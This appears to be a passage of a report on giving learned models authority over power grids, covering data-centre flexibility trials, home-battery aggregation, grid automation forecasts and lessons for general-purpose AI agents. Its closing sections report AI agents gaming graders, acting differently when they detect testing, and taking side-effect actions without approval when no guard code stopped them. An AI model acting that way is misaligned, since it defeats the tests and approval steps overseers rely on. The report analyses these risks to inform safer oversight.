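Learned models have a more direct role in data centres. The start-up Emerald AI makes software called Conductor that slows, pauses or moves computing jobs when a utility asks for a reduction. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, report its first field trial, on 256 graphics processors in a commercial data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. It worked as follows:

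1. The team labelled each job by how much delay its user would tolerate, from none to a 50 per cent loss of speed over several hours.
2. It measured in advance how each job's speed changed as its power fell, and used the results in a simulator trained to predict both.
3. When a request arrived, an algorithm chose which jobs to pause, shrink or run at lower power. One version started with the most flexible jobs and another spread the slowdown across all of them.

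On 1 and 3 May 2025, when local demand peaked, the software cut the cluster's power by 25 per cent over 15 minutes and held it there for three hours. It then restored power gradually, because a sudden rebound could create a new peak. All 33 experiments in the trial met the power targets without slowing any job more than its label allowed.

The scale was tiny. The processors were rated at about 400 watts each, or 102 kW in total, so a 25 per cent cut was at most about 26 kW, roughly what five home batteries can supply. The team chose representative jobs and left work such as live chat services alone. If the 33 experiments count as independent demands, the zero-failure test gives a failure rate below about 9 per cent.

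A London trial in December 2025 was harder. Emerald AI's software received no advance information about when jobs would start or finish on a 130 kW cluster, and National Grid and EPRI sent 22 requests over five days, some without warning. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) report in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* that the requests contained more than 200 power targets and the cluster met all of them. It cut power by 30 per cent within 40 seconds in one test and held reductions for up to ten hours in others.

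Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius' *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026) compares the 40-second response to that of industrial batteries. The comparison is generous, since batteries can respond within about a second, and a fall in frequency has to be stopped within seconds. A 40-second response would be more useful for relieving an overloaded line or restoring reserves.

The London software also kept learning while it ran, working out the "power signature" of each type of job and using it to predict the effect of later cuts. A controller whose model changes in service fails the determinism criterion, and a transmission operator would probably object to it. National Grid had little reason to object here, because it had asked only for a specified power reduction by a specified time, which a power meter could verify.

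Williams and colleagues also moved work from a cluster in Virginia to one in Chicago during a winter peak. They describe the work as live traffic, but a benchmarking tool generated the requests. The Chicago cluster's power use rose by 3.1 kW as it took over the work, so the move eased demand on one grid but added to it on another.

Emerald AI's staff wrote most of both papers, and the company has much to gain from good results. *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company raised $150 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $1.05 billion, with NVIDIA, a partner in the trials, among the investors. The results are more credible because the utilities chose the targets, but none of the trials covered a whole data centre. Axios' *Nvidia backs new data center to reduce electricity spikes* (2025) describes a 96 MW site in Virginia as the first planned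 commercial use. A 25 per cent cut there would be 24 MW, about 900 times the cut in Phoenix.

### Why authority came easily

None of these devices can do much harm alone. A home battery that discharges at the wrong moment adds only 5 kW to the grid, less than the ordinary second-to-second fluctuations. The battery's electronics cap its power, and distribution companies limit exports from each house, typically to 5 kW in South Australia. If the battery or its wiring develops a fault, a local breaker disconnects it.

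The owner also consents, and can usually withdraw. Energy Consumers Australia (2026) found that only 4 to 10 per cent of surveyed battery owners took part in a virtual power plant, although it notes that the country's competition regulator estimates about 24 per cent. A data centre's customers also consent when they accept slower jobs in return for a lower price or an earlier connection.

This fits the green-to-red ranking by Stewart and colleagues. It also means nobody had to decide whether the software was deterministic or exhaustively studied.

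But each of these safeguards applies only to a single device. A 5 kW limit on every house does not limit what 200,000 houses do together. Owners can consent to the use of their own batteries, but they cannot consent on a neighbour's behalf to a disturbed supply. A regional surplus of power will not trip a household breaker, which responds only to excess current in the house. IEEE 1547, the standard for voltage curves, has the same gap. Narang and colleagues note that it sets requirements for individual systems and not for groups of them.

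### How small devices add up

If 200,000 home batteries of 5 kW respond to one price signal together, the total is:

200,000 × 5 kW = 1,000,000 kW = 1,000 MW

That is the output of a large power station. If the batteries were charging at full power when the signal arrived and switched to discharging, the swing would be 2,000 MW.

The danger depends mostly on speed. After England played Germany at Euro 2020, British demand rose by nearly 1,000 MW within minutes as viewers switched on kettles. The grid operator handled the rise, which it could anticipate from the television schedule. In the British blackout of August 2019, two large plants lost 1,380 MW within seconds. On the grid in the earlier safety-filter example, where each 100 MW of imbalance changes frequency by 0.05 Hz a second, a sudden imbalance of 1,000 MW would change it by 0.5 Hz a second. Spread over 15 minutes, the same response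 would be about 67 MW a minute, which generation control and dispatch could follow.

A price signal can also make the batteries overshoot. Suppose a region is 400 MW short and the price jumps. All 200,000 batteries discharge, and the region now has a 600 MW surplus. The price collapses, the batteries stop, and the shortage returns. Every battery has followed its instructions, and each response makes sense for its owner.

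RenewEconomy (2026) reports that about 600,000 Australian homes have batteries, and that those bought with the federal subsidy must be able to join a virtual power plant. At 5 kW each, the batteries add up to 3,000 MW. Aggregators would control 300 MW if 10 per cent of them were enrolled, and 720 MW if 24 per cent were. That capacity would be divided among competing companies with different software.

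Operators of large batteries also have a growing reason to follow prices. Frequency services fell from 39 to 7 per cent of the batteries' net revenue in the year to mid-2025, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Grid-scale battery storage discharging hits all-time quarterly high in Australia's NEM*. Most of the rest comes from buying power when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive.

### What has gone wrong so far

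The documented failures are milder than the calculation suggests. In the Australian trial, firmware upgrades wrongly changed the settings on some batteries, which then supplied less frequency support than their operators had promised. On other occasions, batteries had to charge to bring frequency down while a high price was a signal to discharge. AEMO reports that operators made simple fixes, checking every system's settings daily and blocking responses to price whenever frequency was outside its normal range.

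Those upgrades affected a few megawatts at most, because the whole trial had only 31 MW. The same mistake across 1,000 MW could leave the grid without a reserve that was already paid for. Large power stations already have to follow set procedures for firmware upgrades, and AEMO recommended that the industry develop procedures for small devices.

AEMO also had trouble monitoring the batteries and predicting their behaviour. At any moment it received only 70 to 98 per cent of the expected data from each participant, mainly because home internet connections dropped out. The operators' forecasts often differed materially from what their batteries did. By 2021 AEMO regularly found that its forecasts were less accurate when prices were volatile, as one would expect from a synchronised response on a small scale.

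Evidence is lacking that batteries responding to prices have caused a serious disturbance. The clearest cases of many devices acting alike remain the solar plants at Blue Cut and the small generators in Britain in 2019, which responded to grid faults rather than prices.

### Rules for aggregators

In Australia, a single battery of 5 MW or more has to take part in central dispatch, so whoever runs it must tell the market operator, AEMO, what it will do and follow AEMO's instructions. When AEMO wrote in 2021, no such rule applied to 1,000 home batteries with the same total power. An aggregator controlling 1,000 MW of home batteries would also have been exempt.

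AEMC, the commission that writes Australia's electricity market rules, addressed part of the problem in December 2024 by allowing virtual power plants to bid against large generators. In the overshoot example, the dispatch software would use the batteries' bids to call on 400 MW instead of receiving 1,000. AEMO's *Voluntarily Scheduled Resource Guidelines* (2025), a draft of the detailed rules, covers measurements, bidding and whether participants follow instructions. Bidding starts in May 2027, according to PV Tech's *Virtual power plants in Australia to compete with large-scale generators from 2027*.

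The scheme's main weakness is that it is voluntary. An aggregator that finds forecasting difficult can stay out, leaving its batteries invisible to the operator. Payments may partly make up for this. Since June 2025, market participants whose actions push frequency away from 50 Hz have had to pay those who help restore it, according to Energy-Storage.news' *AEMO launches new Frequency Performance Payments reform for Australia's NEM*.

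Rules for data centres are less settled. Williams and colleagues note that a FERC order of December 2025 led some US grid operators to revise their terms, which may let data centres connect if they accept cuts to their power. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported six months later that utilities and data centres were still looking for common operating guidelines. Even without these, Google has made agreements with five US utilities for a total of 1,000 MW of reductions, as much as the 200,000 batteries (*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, 2026).

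### A precedent for transmission?

Algorithms at the grid edge have authority mostly because the failure of any one device has little consequence. The voltage curves would have received theirs regardless of opinions about neural networks, and in the battery markets a learned forecast acts through conventional dispatch. Only the data-centre trials put a learned model close to the controls, where it selected which computing jobs to slow down to meet a power reduction set by people at the utilities.

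That division of work is still useful evidence for the optimists. A utility can accept software it does not understand if the utility sets the target, measures the result and loses little when the software fails. Some transmission jobs could be arranged in the same way, such as dividing a required change in output among many batteries. But while a data centre that ignores a request leaves demand unchanged, switching the wrong transmission line can overload others.

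The precedent is weaker still when one company controls many small devices together. A company that can move 1,000 MW with one command can affect the grid as much as a large power station, even if its equipment sits in people's garages. Its software, and every update to it, should face the same scrutiny as a controller of that size on the transmission grid.

A device's failure can also become more serious once the grid depends on it. If the Phoenix cluster had ignored its instructions, nobody outside the data centre would have noticed. But Emerald AI's main selling point is that flexible data centres can connect before utilities build new lines for them. A utility that connects 4,000 MW of data centres on the promise of a 25 per cent cut is relying on the software for 1,000 MW when the grid is most strained. As a backup, the utility could keep a conventional relay that disconnects any data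 centre whose demand stays above the agreed level. A software failure would then cut off the data centre without affecting other customers.

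## Forecasts of when learned models will control transmission grids

Few forecasts give both a date when learned models will act on the transmission grid and the amount of authority they will have. Many use "AI" for anything from a demand forecast to a controller that opens breakers by itself. In January 2025, Gartner, which sells advice to utilities' technology managers, predicted that 40 per cent of power companies and utilities would "deploy AI-driven operators in control rooms" by 2027 (Gartner, 2025). The uses it lists are data processing, predictive maintenance and anomaly detection, none of which needs authority to act, so a utility with one anomaly detector might count towards the 40 per cent. Although "AI-driven operators" suggests software doing an operator's job, the headline refers only to "AI adoption", and Gartner also tells clients to train control-room staff to oversee the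 AI.

### Forecasts of advice

The companies that run transmission grids mostly expect learned models to be advisory tools. Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, wrote in October 2026, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid." Khan expects AI to help plan outages, check how well power plants follow dispatch and assess the health of transformers.

The Texas operator's plans are less clear. In its August 2025 white paper, ERCOT writes of "AI-driven automation" that could improve real-time control, but elsewhere describes AI that makes recommendations to operators. It listed two current uses of machine learning, neither of which controls the grid: forecasting batteries' charge and the demand of large flexible customers, and spotting unusual market prices.

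Staff at Britain's operator, NESO, schedule generators through a 47-step analysis, much of it manual. NESO's *Volta* describes a project to find out whether AI could recommend schedules from a day to four hours ahead. In the wider plan, which Woodhouse (2026) presented in April, learned forecasts feed a series of dispatch optimisers, and displays help operators decide. NESO is also designing a "Grand Optimiser" with Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The design work is to produce an architecture plan, a development roadmap and a mock-up of the interface. A separate NESO roadmap covers changes to scheduling and dispatch tools through 2028. An optimiser that instructed generators by itself before then would go well beyond these plans.

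A machine learning working group led by Antoine Marot of RTE finished its report for CIGRE, the international grid association, in 2024. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* concentrates on five uses, which it presents as parts of an operator's workflow: forecasting renewable output, assessing grid security, managing alarms, inspecting equipment from images and relieving congestion. The group surveyed 109 people, 58 of them from system operators, in late 2022 and early 2023. Cremer and colleagues' roadmap probably draws on the same survey, since the numbers match and the two groups share members, so the two documents should not count as independent evidence. The answers are also nearly four years old and may be out of date, given how quickly AI changes.

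ENTSO-E's *RDI Roadmap 2024* (2024) sets European operators' research goals up to 2034. Its milestones for control rooms include AI as decision support, according to FlexSource's *ENTSO-E RDI Roadmap 2024-2034*.

The US government's targets are more ambitious, but they are about speed and cost. In February 2026 the Department of Energy published 26 challenges for its Genesis Mission, a national AI research programme (POWER Magazine, *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges*). The department's *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy* aims for decisions 20 to 100 times faster and an improvement of at least 10 per cent in cost and reliability, but gives no date. At those speeds, a ten-hour study would take 6 to 30 minutes, which would help a planner a great deal without giving the software any authority. One of the programme's grid projects, a $14 million effort led by Brookhaven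 Lab, is meant to give utilities better tools for planning and operation. The department and its laboratories have an interest in large targets, which help to justify their budgets.

### Forecasts of control

Vendors are more willing to predict closed-loop control. In a podcast sponsored by Siemens Grid Software, which sells control-room systems, Chester discusses how utilities can move step by step from operator support to closed-loop control, but gives no date. Verdantix, a research firm that advises buyers of such software, is more cautious. Its *Market Insight* predicts that AI in grid operations "will scale only where it strengthens operator control".

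The boldest forecast from people close to control rooms is in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition*, by Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022) at RTE, TenneT, EPRI and Delft University of Technology. The paper notes that automatic controls have already taken over generator dispatch, the reconnection of lines after brief faults and, increasingly, voltage control. It predicts that operators will spend their time planning ahead, and that the only events they still manage in real time will be unplanned outages that automatic reclosing cannot fix. The forecast is about automation in general, whether or not it uses learned models, and it gives no date.

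China's planning commission (NDRC) and energy administration (NEA) set target dates in *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025), issued in September 2025. Trivium China (2025), a consultancy, summarises the targets as more than ten pilot projects and five specialised language models by 2027, and breakthroughs in AI-enabled grid dispatch by 2030. A government plan is partly an instruction to officials, so it is weak evidence of what the government expects. "AI-enabled dispatch" could also mean anything from a better forecast to a controller acting alone. Gao Hongchao, a Chinese expert on virtual power plants, says in Eco-Business' *How far can AI improve China's power grid?* that a grid that puts reliability first cannot make full use of AI for dispatch, and that AI mostly assists with decisions.

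### How earlier forecasts turned out

In July 2003, a month before the north-eastern blackout, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Grid 2030* described "a fully automated power delivery network" that would monitor and control "every customer and node" by 2030. Its first goal was a prototype of automated grid operation, and its last was for all US power to flow through a "smart grid". It also called for a national backbone of superconducting cables.

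The United States has no such backbone, and people still run its control rooms. The forecast was more accurate about the customer's end of the grid, where two-way meters and automatic cuts in demand are now common. "Smart grid" is too vague to score. *Grid 2030* also covered automation of every kind, so its failure is little evidence about learned models in particular.

In 2017 Demis Hassabis, who leads the AI company DeepMind, said it might be possible to save 10 per cent of Britain's energy use through optimisation alone. DeepMind's software had cut the energy used for cooling in Google's data centres by 40 per cent, and Hassabis wanted to try something similar "at National Grid-scale", according to Environment+Energy Leader's *DeepMind and National Grid in Talks to Use AI* (2017). National Grid, which ran the British system at the time, said the talks were at a very early stage. NESO has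 since taken over that job, along with the 47 steps. A data centre was a much easier place to start, because Google owned the equipment and would bear the consequences of a mistake.

In about 2019 Utility Dive reported that researchers and vendors expected AI to make grid management "fully autonomous in real time". Yingchen Zhang of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory said the goal was to take system operators "out of the loop". Zhang gave no date, and warned that getting there would take trials because one wrong decision could black out the system. The evidence at the time was thin, and included a battery pilot in four Colorado houses and a simulation in which a network responded to a line failure 12 times faster than operators do.

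In June 2026, an engineer at the laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, gave a very different account of AI's role. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) describes AI that assists operators, automates repetitive tasks and puts data in context. It lists obstacles including confidentiality agreements that keep grid data out of training sets, utilities' refusal to use cloud computing, extreme cases that the AI has never encountered, and the question of how AI would fit NERC's certification of operators. Both accounts are individual researchers' presentations of their work, so the change may not reflect a decision by the laboratory.

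Duke Energy, a large US utility, told Utility Dive that within three to five years it would develop and deploy AI to "more fully automate" outage management and power flow. That period ended in about 2024, but almost any progress would count as automating them "more fully."

Researchers in 2019 were broadly right about what learned controllers would be able to do in simulation. Expectations about how much authority the controllers would have were less accurate. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70 per cent of grid operators used AI to manage and plan their equipment, but only 23 per cent used it in daily operations, such as forecasting demand. The operators preferred to keep it in an advisory role.

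Still, the old forecasts don't show that today's are also too early. AI is far more capable than it was in 2019, and forecasters can predict an event too early several times before it happens.

### How long earlier automation took

The history of other grid controls gives a rough guide to how long permission takes:

| Control | Starting point | Routine use or permission | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
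| Computer-based line relays | Pacific Gas and Electric's trial, 1971 | Commercial microprocessor relays, 1980s | 10 to 15 years |
| Voltage control by small inverters | IEEE 1547 prohibited it, 2003 | Allowed in 2014, required as a capability in 2018 | 11 to 15 years |
| Home batteries in Australia's central dispatch | AEMO's trial, about 2019 | Bidding due to start in May 2027 | 8 years |

If learned voltage control takes 8 to 15 years to become routine after the Jiangsu trial of November 2019, it would reach that point between late 2027 and late 2034.

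That range is an inference from three cases and is probably too early. All three technologies succeeded, so they leave out abandoned projects such as PJM's forecasting model, which was dropped for lack of staff. Engineers had also written the rules that the relays and inverters followed. The Jiangsu team calculated the effects of its controller's actions in software. If the forecast should count from the first well-documented trial in which a learned model's commands reached transmission equipment, that trial may not have happened yet.

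### What could speed adoption or slow it

As inverters replace spinning generators, grid inertia falls and more problems will develop as fast as the Iberian blackout did. That speed is a strong argument for automation but a weaker one for learned models, since a simple rule can act just as fast. Learned models have an advantage only where the right action depends on many conditions at once.

Congestion is the clearest financial reason to give learned models control. CSIS estimates that it costs the United States over $20 billion a year, because operators have to use expensive power stations when lines are full. A controller that cut that cost by 5 per cent would save $1 billion a year, possibly with breakers that utilities already own. But operators have less incentive to adopt one than if they bore the full cost of congestion, because customers pay much of it and the operator would be blamed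 for a blackout.

Staff shortages could hasten or delay the move to learned models. ERCOT names workforce constraints among the industry's problems, and a control room with too few operators has good reason to automate. But it may also lack the staff to run a long trial, review rejected recommendations or notice that a model has gone out of date.

Rapid progress in AI will speed up some of the work. Tools like the one that wrote proofs about software libraries could also help engineers build better simulators, write filters and find a controller's weak points. But better AI cannot make rare faults happen more often, and it has little influence over how fast a standards committee votes. As controller development gets faster, collecting service evidence and agreeing on rules will account for a larger share of the remaining delay.

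Reliability standards take years to come into force, even when FERC orders them. The ride-through standard for inverter-based plants took effect three years after FERC's order. If FERC gave a similar order for learned controls in early 2027, the first rules might apply in 2030. A single scheme could be approved sooner, because a western reliability coordinator already reviews remedial action schemes individually. In principle, an owner could submit one that contained a small neural network with frozen weights.

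It is harder to predict when questions of liability will be settled. NERC's white paper calls for operators to have the final input on AI-generated actions, and an operator with that input will also be expected to answer for the result. A utility that removed the operator would need to agree with its regulator and its supplier on who was responsible instead. CSIS expects the adoption of AI for real-time and automated responses to be "a slow process" unless policymakers set clear objectives, the industry learns quickly and suitable safeguards are in place.

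A single accident could outweigh all of this. If investigators traced a blackout to a learned controller, regulators might suspend every copy of it, and perhaps unrelated models too. An accident under manual control could instead speed the adoption of learned controllers. Spain changed its voltage-control rule for renewable plants soon after the Iberian blackout.

### Which functions are likely to come first

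No published forecast ranks grid functions by when learned models will control them. The ranking below is an inference from evidence on how much harm one wrong action does, whether anyone can reverse it, how often the controller faces a real test, and how well simple limits can contain the controller. The dates are guesses at when learned models will first perform each function routinely on a transmission grid without approval, and are much less certain than the order.

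| Rank | Function | Reason for its place | Rough date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dispatch of individual large batteries | Hardware caps the power, and most errors only cost the owner money | Late 2020s |
| 2 | Local voltage control | Steps are small and reversible, and real tests are frequent | Around 2030 |
| 3 | Generator set points for relieving overloaded lines | Conventional software can check each instruction, but an error can affect a region | Early 2030s |
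| 4 | Topology changes | One wrong switching action can overload other lines at once | Mid-2030s or later |
| 5 | Fast line protection | Nobody can review a trip in time, and both kinds of error are dangerous | 2040s, if ever |
| 6 | Automatic load shedding | Every action cuts off customers, and real tests are extremely rare | Last, if ever |

Batteries controlled one at a time come first because their owners already let software choose when to charge and discharge, and the market operator's dispatch still enforces the line limits. A learned model that moved 1,000 MW of batteries with a single command would belong in third place, with generator set points.

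Failures of voltage control can do harm, as they did in Spain and Portugal. Voltage control still ranks second because engineers can start with a few transformers or capacitors in one area, limit the number of steps, and leave a conventional relay in place to disconnect equipment if voltage moves too far out of range. A voltage controller can also build a service record faster than any of the controls ranked below it.

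The order of the next two, set points and topology, could change. Topology changes cost less, so high congestion costs might persuade an operator to try learned switching first. Set points are still the better first step on technical grounds, because an operator can change a generator's output gradually and stop halfway, while a breaker is either open or closed. Learned controllers have also done much worse on large simulated grids than on the 14-substation one. Learned models will probably advise on topology years before they control it.

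Protection already uses small learned components, such as PSRC's arc-detecting network, but a network that decides every trip is still a long way off. Learned models could also choose relay settings for engineers to review, and most of the reasons for the low ranking would not apply to that use.

Load shedding comes last because it is so rare that there is almost no chance to learn from experience. NESO estimates that a milder fall in frequency would happen once in 23 years. Even if Britain's relays had to act that often, it would take about 1,500 years to record 65 correct responses in a row. The existing relays are simple and already fast enough. A learned model might be more useful for deciding in advance which districts each relay should disconnect.

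### Signs to watch

The most informative sign would be formal approval, such as a reliability coordinator accepting a remedial action scheme that contains a learned model, or a NERC standard that specifies how to test learned controls. Either would show that an organisation with legal duties had accepted a particular kind of evidence. The conditions of approval would matter as much, especially whether the owner had to freeze the model's weights and what happened after retraining.

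An operator could also publish results from live, unattended control. A convincing report would cover at least several months and include a public log, which trials so far have lacked. Such results could come from China's pilot projects, due by 2027, or from NESO's Grand Optimiser, if its instructions ever go to generators without human approval.

Small isolated grids may be the first to give learned models control, because a mistake there cannot spread to a neighbouring region and any saving in fuel or staff matters more. NLR's list of Genesis projects includes AURORA-AI, a University of Alaska Fairbanks project on "real-time AI" for the state's utilities. That phrase covers advice as well as control, so the project is an example of control only if its software sends commands.

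If an operator gave a learned controller authority and then returned it to an advisory role, the operator's reasons would show which part of the safety case had failed.

Surveys of AI adoption are a poor guide to when learned models will control transmission grids. In Gartner's survey, 94 per cent of utilities' technology chiefs planned to spend more on AI in 2025. But spending, the number of tools in control rooms and the speed of decisions could all keep rising while an operator still approved every action.

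## What the grid's history implies for general-purpose AI

The learned controllers described so far each do one job. Developers train general-purpose models on a vast range of text, and often images, and users can then give them almost any task in writing. The best-known kind is the large language model, the software behind chatbots. Companies now let such models run programs and take actions, so offices and hospitals must decide when a machine may act without approval, as utilities did with relays. Trashchenkov (2026) notes in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* that this work is still almost entirely experimental in power engineering.

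### Assistants for control-room operators

The National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly NREL, is developing an assistant called eGridGPT. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that takes as input an operator's question, live measurements, an estimate of the grid's state and the results of simulated failures. It is also trained on operating procedures, because operators must comply with thousands of pages of them. NERC's standards alone ran to 1,926 pages.

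eGridGPT's model proposes actions, and a digital twin, or simulated copy of the grid, tests them. The system discards any that would cause serious disruption and shows the operator the rest, but it cannot carry them out itself. Choi and colleagues also want a person to decide because the software is not legally accountable.

A second report, *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), explains how the assistant would use physics solvers. If an operator asked for a stability study, the assistant would write a short program to run the stability simulator. If the result showed cascading outages, it would write another to test a different dispatch. The digital twin runs on a commercial control-room system, and its model of the western grid includes 15,973 buses and 265 remedial action schemes.

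The published evaluation is thin. In the first report's only case study, a language model matched equipment names in a control-room model with those in a planning model in less than a minute, compared with several weeks by hand. Simulations of one event gave very similar results with the converted model and the original. This is useful, since outdated planning models also hampered PNNL's tuning of the Jim Bridger scheme. But the case study does not test the assistant's advice in an emergency. Choi and colleagues plan to use NERC's exam for human operators as a benchmark but report no scores.

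A newer part of the project deals with floods of alarms. Choi and colleagues estimate that Texas operators could have faced more than 100,000 alarms a day during the winter storm of February 2021, compared with about 1,000 normally. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* shows a tool that interprets alarms and proposes steps for the operator to accept or reject, such as restarting a data link or redispatching generators. Redispatch changes the grid, so a tool that carried it out once the operator accepted would have moved from giving advice to acting with approval.

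Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) connects language models to pandapower, an open-source power flow program, through seven permitted functions. It is a different system from Grid Mind, State Grid's voltage controller. One agent finds the cheapest dispatch and another simulates outages. The paper also describes an agent that uses weather forecasts to simulate hurricane damage. The prototype works on standard test grids and controls no equipment.

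Jin and colleagues tested six language models. All six solved the dispatch problem on a 118-bus grid every time, but pandapower did the calculation, so this mainly shows that the models called the right function. Finding the most dangerous outages was a better test. Five models listed the same five lines and reported a worst overload of 137 per cent. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, listed a different line in place of one of these and reported 165 per cent.

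Jin and colleagues had no reference answer and attributed the difference to how the models were built and trained. But a solver's result for a given outage should not depend on which model requested it. If 165 per cent is correct, the majority missed the worst outage. The grid has only 186 lines and transformers, so a conventional program could have simulated every outage and shown which answer was correct.

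### Determinism and consistency

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Engineers can turn off this randomness and freeze the weights if they run the model themselves, as eGridGPT's developers intend. A utility that relies on a developer's online service has less control. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash while preparing a benchmark in mid-2026 (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). Before they ran the final tests, Google had retired the model and was sending requests to a successor. This is like a manufacturer replacing a relay in a utility's substation.

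Their benchmark shows why repeatable output is not enough. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues put every question to each model six times and calculated two scores:

- Single-try accuracy is the share of individual answers that are right. The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent.
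- Consistent accuracy is the chance of getting a whole group right, with four tries at each of its four questions, or 16 correct answers in all. The same five models averaged 86 per cent.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8 per cent of single tries and got all 16 tries at a question right 92.4 per cent of the time. If its errors were independent, the second figure would be about 70 per cent (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It was higher because the model got the same few questions wrong almost every time, so removing randomness would barely help. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from answers that varied.

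This pattern affects how much an engineer has to test. Tests of a distance relay at a few points on a line also cover the points between them. For the 12 best language models, however, correct answers to three variants of a question did not guarantee a correct answer to the fourth. Among the groups of four variants with any error, 61 to 85 per cent had an error on only one variant.

The rates do not carry over to a control room. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, and allowed no tools. About 73 per cent of wrong answers came from misreading images, whereas most grid data are numbers. On mathematical and rule-following questions, GPT-6.2 Astra's consistent accuracy was 98.3 per cent. The results do show that single-try accuracy overstates how reliable a model is. They do not show that people are more reliable than models, because people got 90.8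 per cent of their single attempts at the original questions right and nobody measured their consistency.

### Physics, narrowness and exhaustive study

A language model learns about circuits mostly from text, so GridMind and eGridGPT leave the calculations to physics-based solvers. The model still chooses what to calculate, and that choice probably caused the disagreement over the worst outage.

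Engineers can limit what a general model is allowed to do, even though the model itself is not narrow. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) put ordinary code between a language model and a simulated Greek grid. The code blocks unlisted tools and requires approval for any action with side effects. These limits held in all 1,416 test runs. Without the code, the model took actions with side effects without approval in all 45 runs that called for them.

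A short list of permitted actions is enough when every action on it is acceptable, as with the transformer tap. But opening a breaker may be right in one condition and disastrous in another, so a solver has to check each command against the current state of the grid. That check is only as good as the solver's model, and a check for overloaded lines would also pass a command that was safe but pointless.

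Exhaustive study is the hardest criterion for a general model to meet. *GridCoPilot for Thermal Events* (Chaturvedi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that turns questions about grid reliability into database queries. The model was right on all 64 queries, which covered two kinds of question, two types of event and 16 regions, but the researchers caution that its performance on more varied wording needs further study. An operator can phrase a question in countless ways, so no test can cover them all. Limiting operators to a fixed menu of questions would make testing easy, but then a simple database form could replace the language model.

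Guidance for industry is similarly cautious. CISA and eight other cybersecurity and law-enforcement agencies, from seven countries in all, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) on using AI in the computers that run industrial equipment. In SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, a security executive reads it as urging caution about letting language models make safety decisions, because they are unpredictable and hard to explain.

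*AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid* (Knuckey, 2026), an opinion column based largely on interviews with vendors, proposes four requirements: the same answer every time, structured knowledge of the equipment, an ability to answer "I don't know", and a record that people can audit. The list omits narrowness, which would be the hardest property for general-purpose products to provide.

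### Four lessons from the grid

**Companies should grant AI authority one function at a time.** Utilities approved automatic controls this way. A company could likewise let a general model refund customers up to $50 without letting it change suppliers' bank details, even if the model can do both. But if 10,000 companies each gave the same model a small permission, a shared flaw could affect them all at once, as happened with inverters at Blue Cut.

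**A second language model may be a poor backup for the first.** In one group of Kelly and colleagues' questions, 15 of the 18 models, from three developers, failed the same variant. All 18 together gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that variant, but only 11 out of 324 on the other three. A backup that works on a different principle, such as a spending cap in ordinary code or a conventional relay on the grid, is safer.

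The grid's history suggests that people who deploy AI agents should investigate every failure. Kroposki lists "preoccupation with failure" among the habits of highly reliable organisations such as utilities. With a log of an agent's instructions, inputs, model version and actions, an investigator could ask the questions that owners must answer about remedial action schemes. The hardest to answer would be whether the agent responded as designed, because nobody wrote down how the model should respond to each input. A user who repeats a failed request until it works hides the failure, like an owner who replaces a relay without finding out what was wrong. The five best models in Kelly and colleagues' tests each got at least one answer right in every group, so retrying would have made them look almost perfect.

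Staged deployment rests on the principle that a model's scope should widen only on evidence, and that evidence has to come from the function in question. A year of good draft emails is little evidence of whether a model should send payments. Choi and colleagues want standards and certification for AI in power systems, with tests for specific jobs such as simulating outages, and suggest that independent auditors check compliance.

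Utilities often learned these lessons late, after events such as the San Diego blackout of 2011.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a relay, which has no goals and cannot learn that it is being tested, a general model trained to complete tasks may find a way to score well without doing the work. Trashchenkov kept the marking software out of the agents' reach because an agent with access could check its answers against it. Trashchenkov argues that a written instruction not to do so would be no safeguard.

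A model might also respond differently if it detected from its input that it was being tested. Conventional software can do this only if somebody programs it to, and an auditor can look for that code. In a general model, the behaviour could arise from training, and an auditor might be unable to find it in the weights. A clean record would then be much weaker evidence, because zero-failure testing assumes that the controller behaves in service as it did in the test. An unseen trial on live data reduces the problem because the inputs are real, but the model might still detect that its commands have no effect.

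Most grid failures are local and happen often enough for engineers to learn from them. Developers can also learn from the frequent small mistakes of general models, but people use these models in thousands of settings, with no common definition of a misoperation and often no duty to report one. The most serious failures, such as an agent causing damage through many computer systems at once, may be too rare to learn from and too harmful to accept as a way of learning. The grid also has rare, severe failures, such as the 2003 blackout.

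General models also change too quickly to build a long record. Of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, 16 came out after the researchers finished collecting questions in late July 2026, about four months before they published. In four months, a voltage controller working at the Jiangsu trial's pace would handle about 4,800 real demands. If the demands were independent and the controller never failed, that record would put its failure rate below about 1 in 1,600. A remedial action scheme with five demands a year would handle only one or two in the same period.

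A utility can keep an older model in service if it has the weights, but it then gives up the improvements in newer ones. It also has to keep the settings fixed, because a model's record at one setting may not apply at another. GPT-6.2 Astra's consistent accuracy fell from 92.4 to 74.3 per cent when Kelly and colleagues reduced how much it reasoned before answering.

### Models that check their own work

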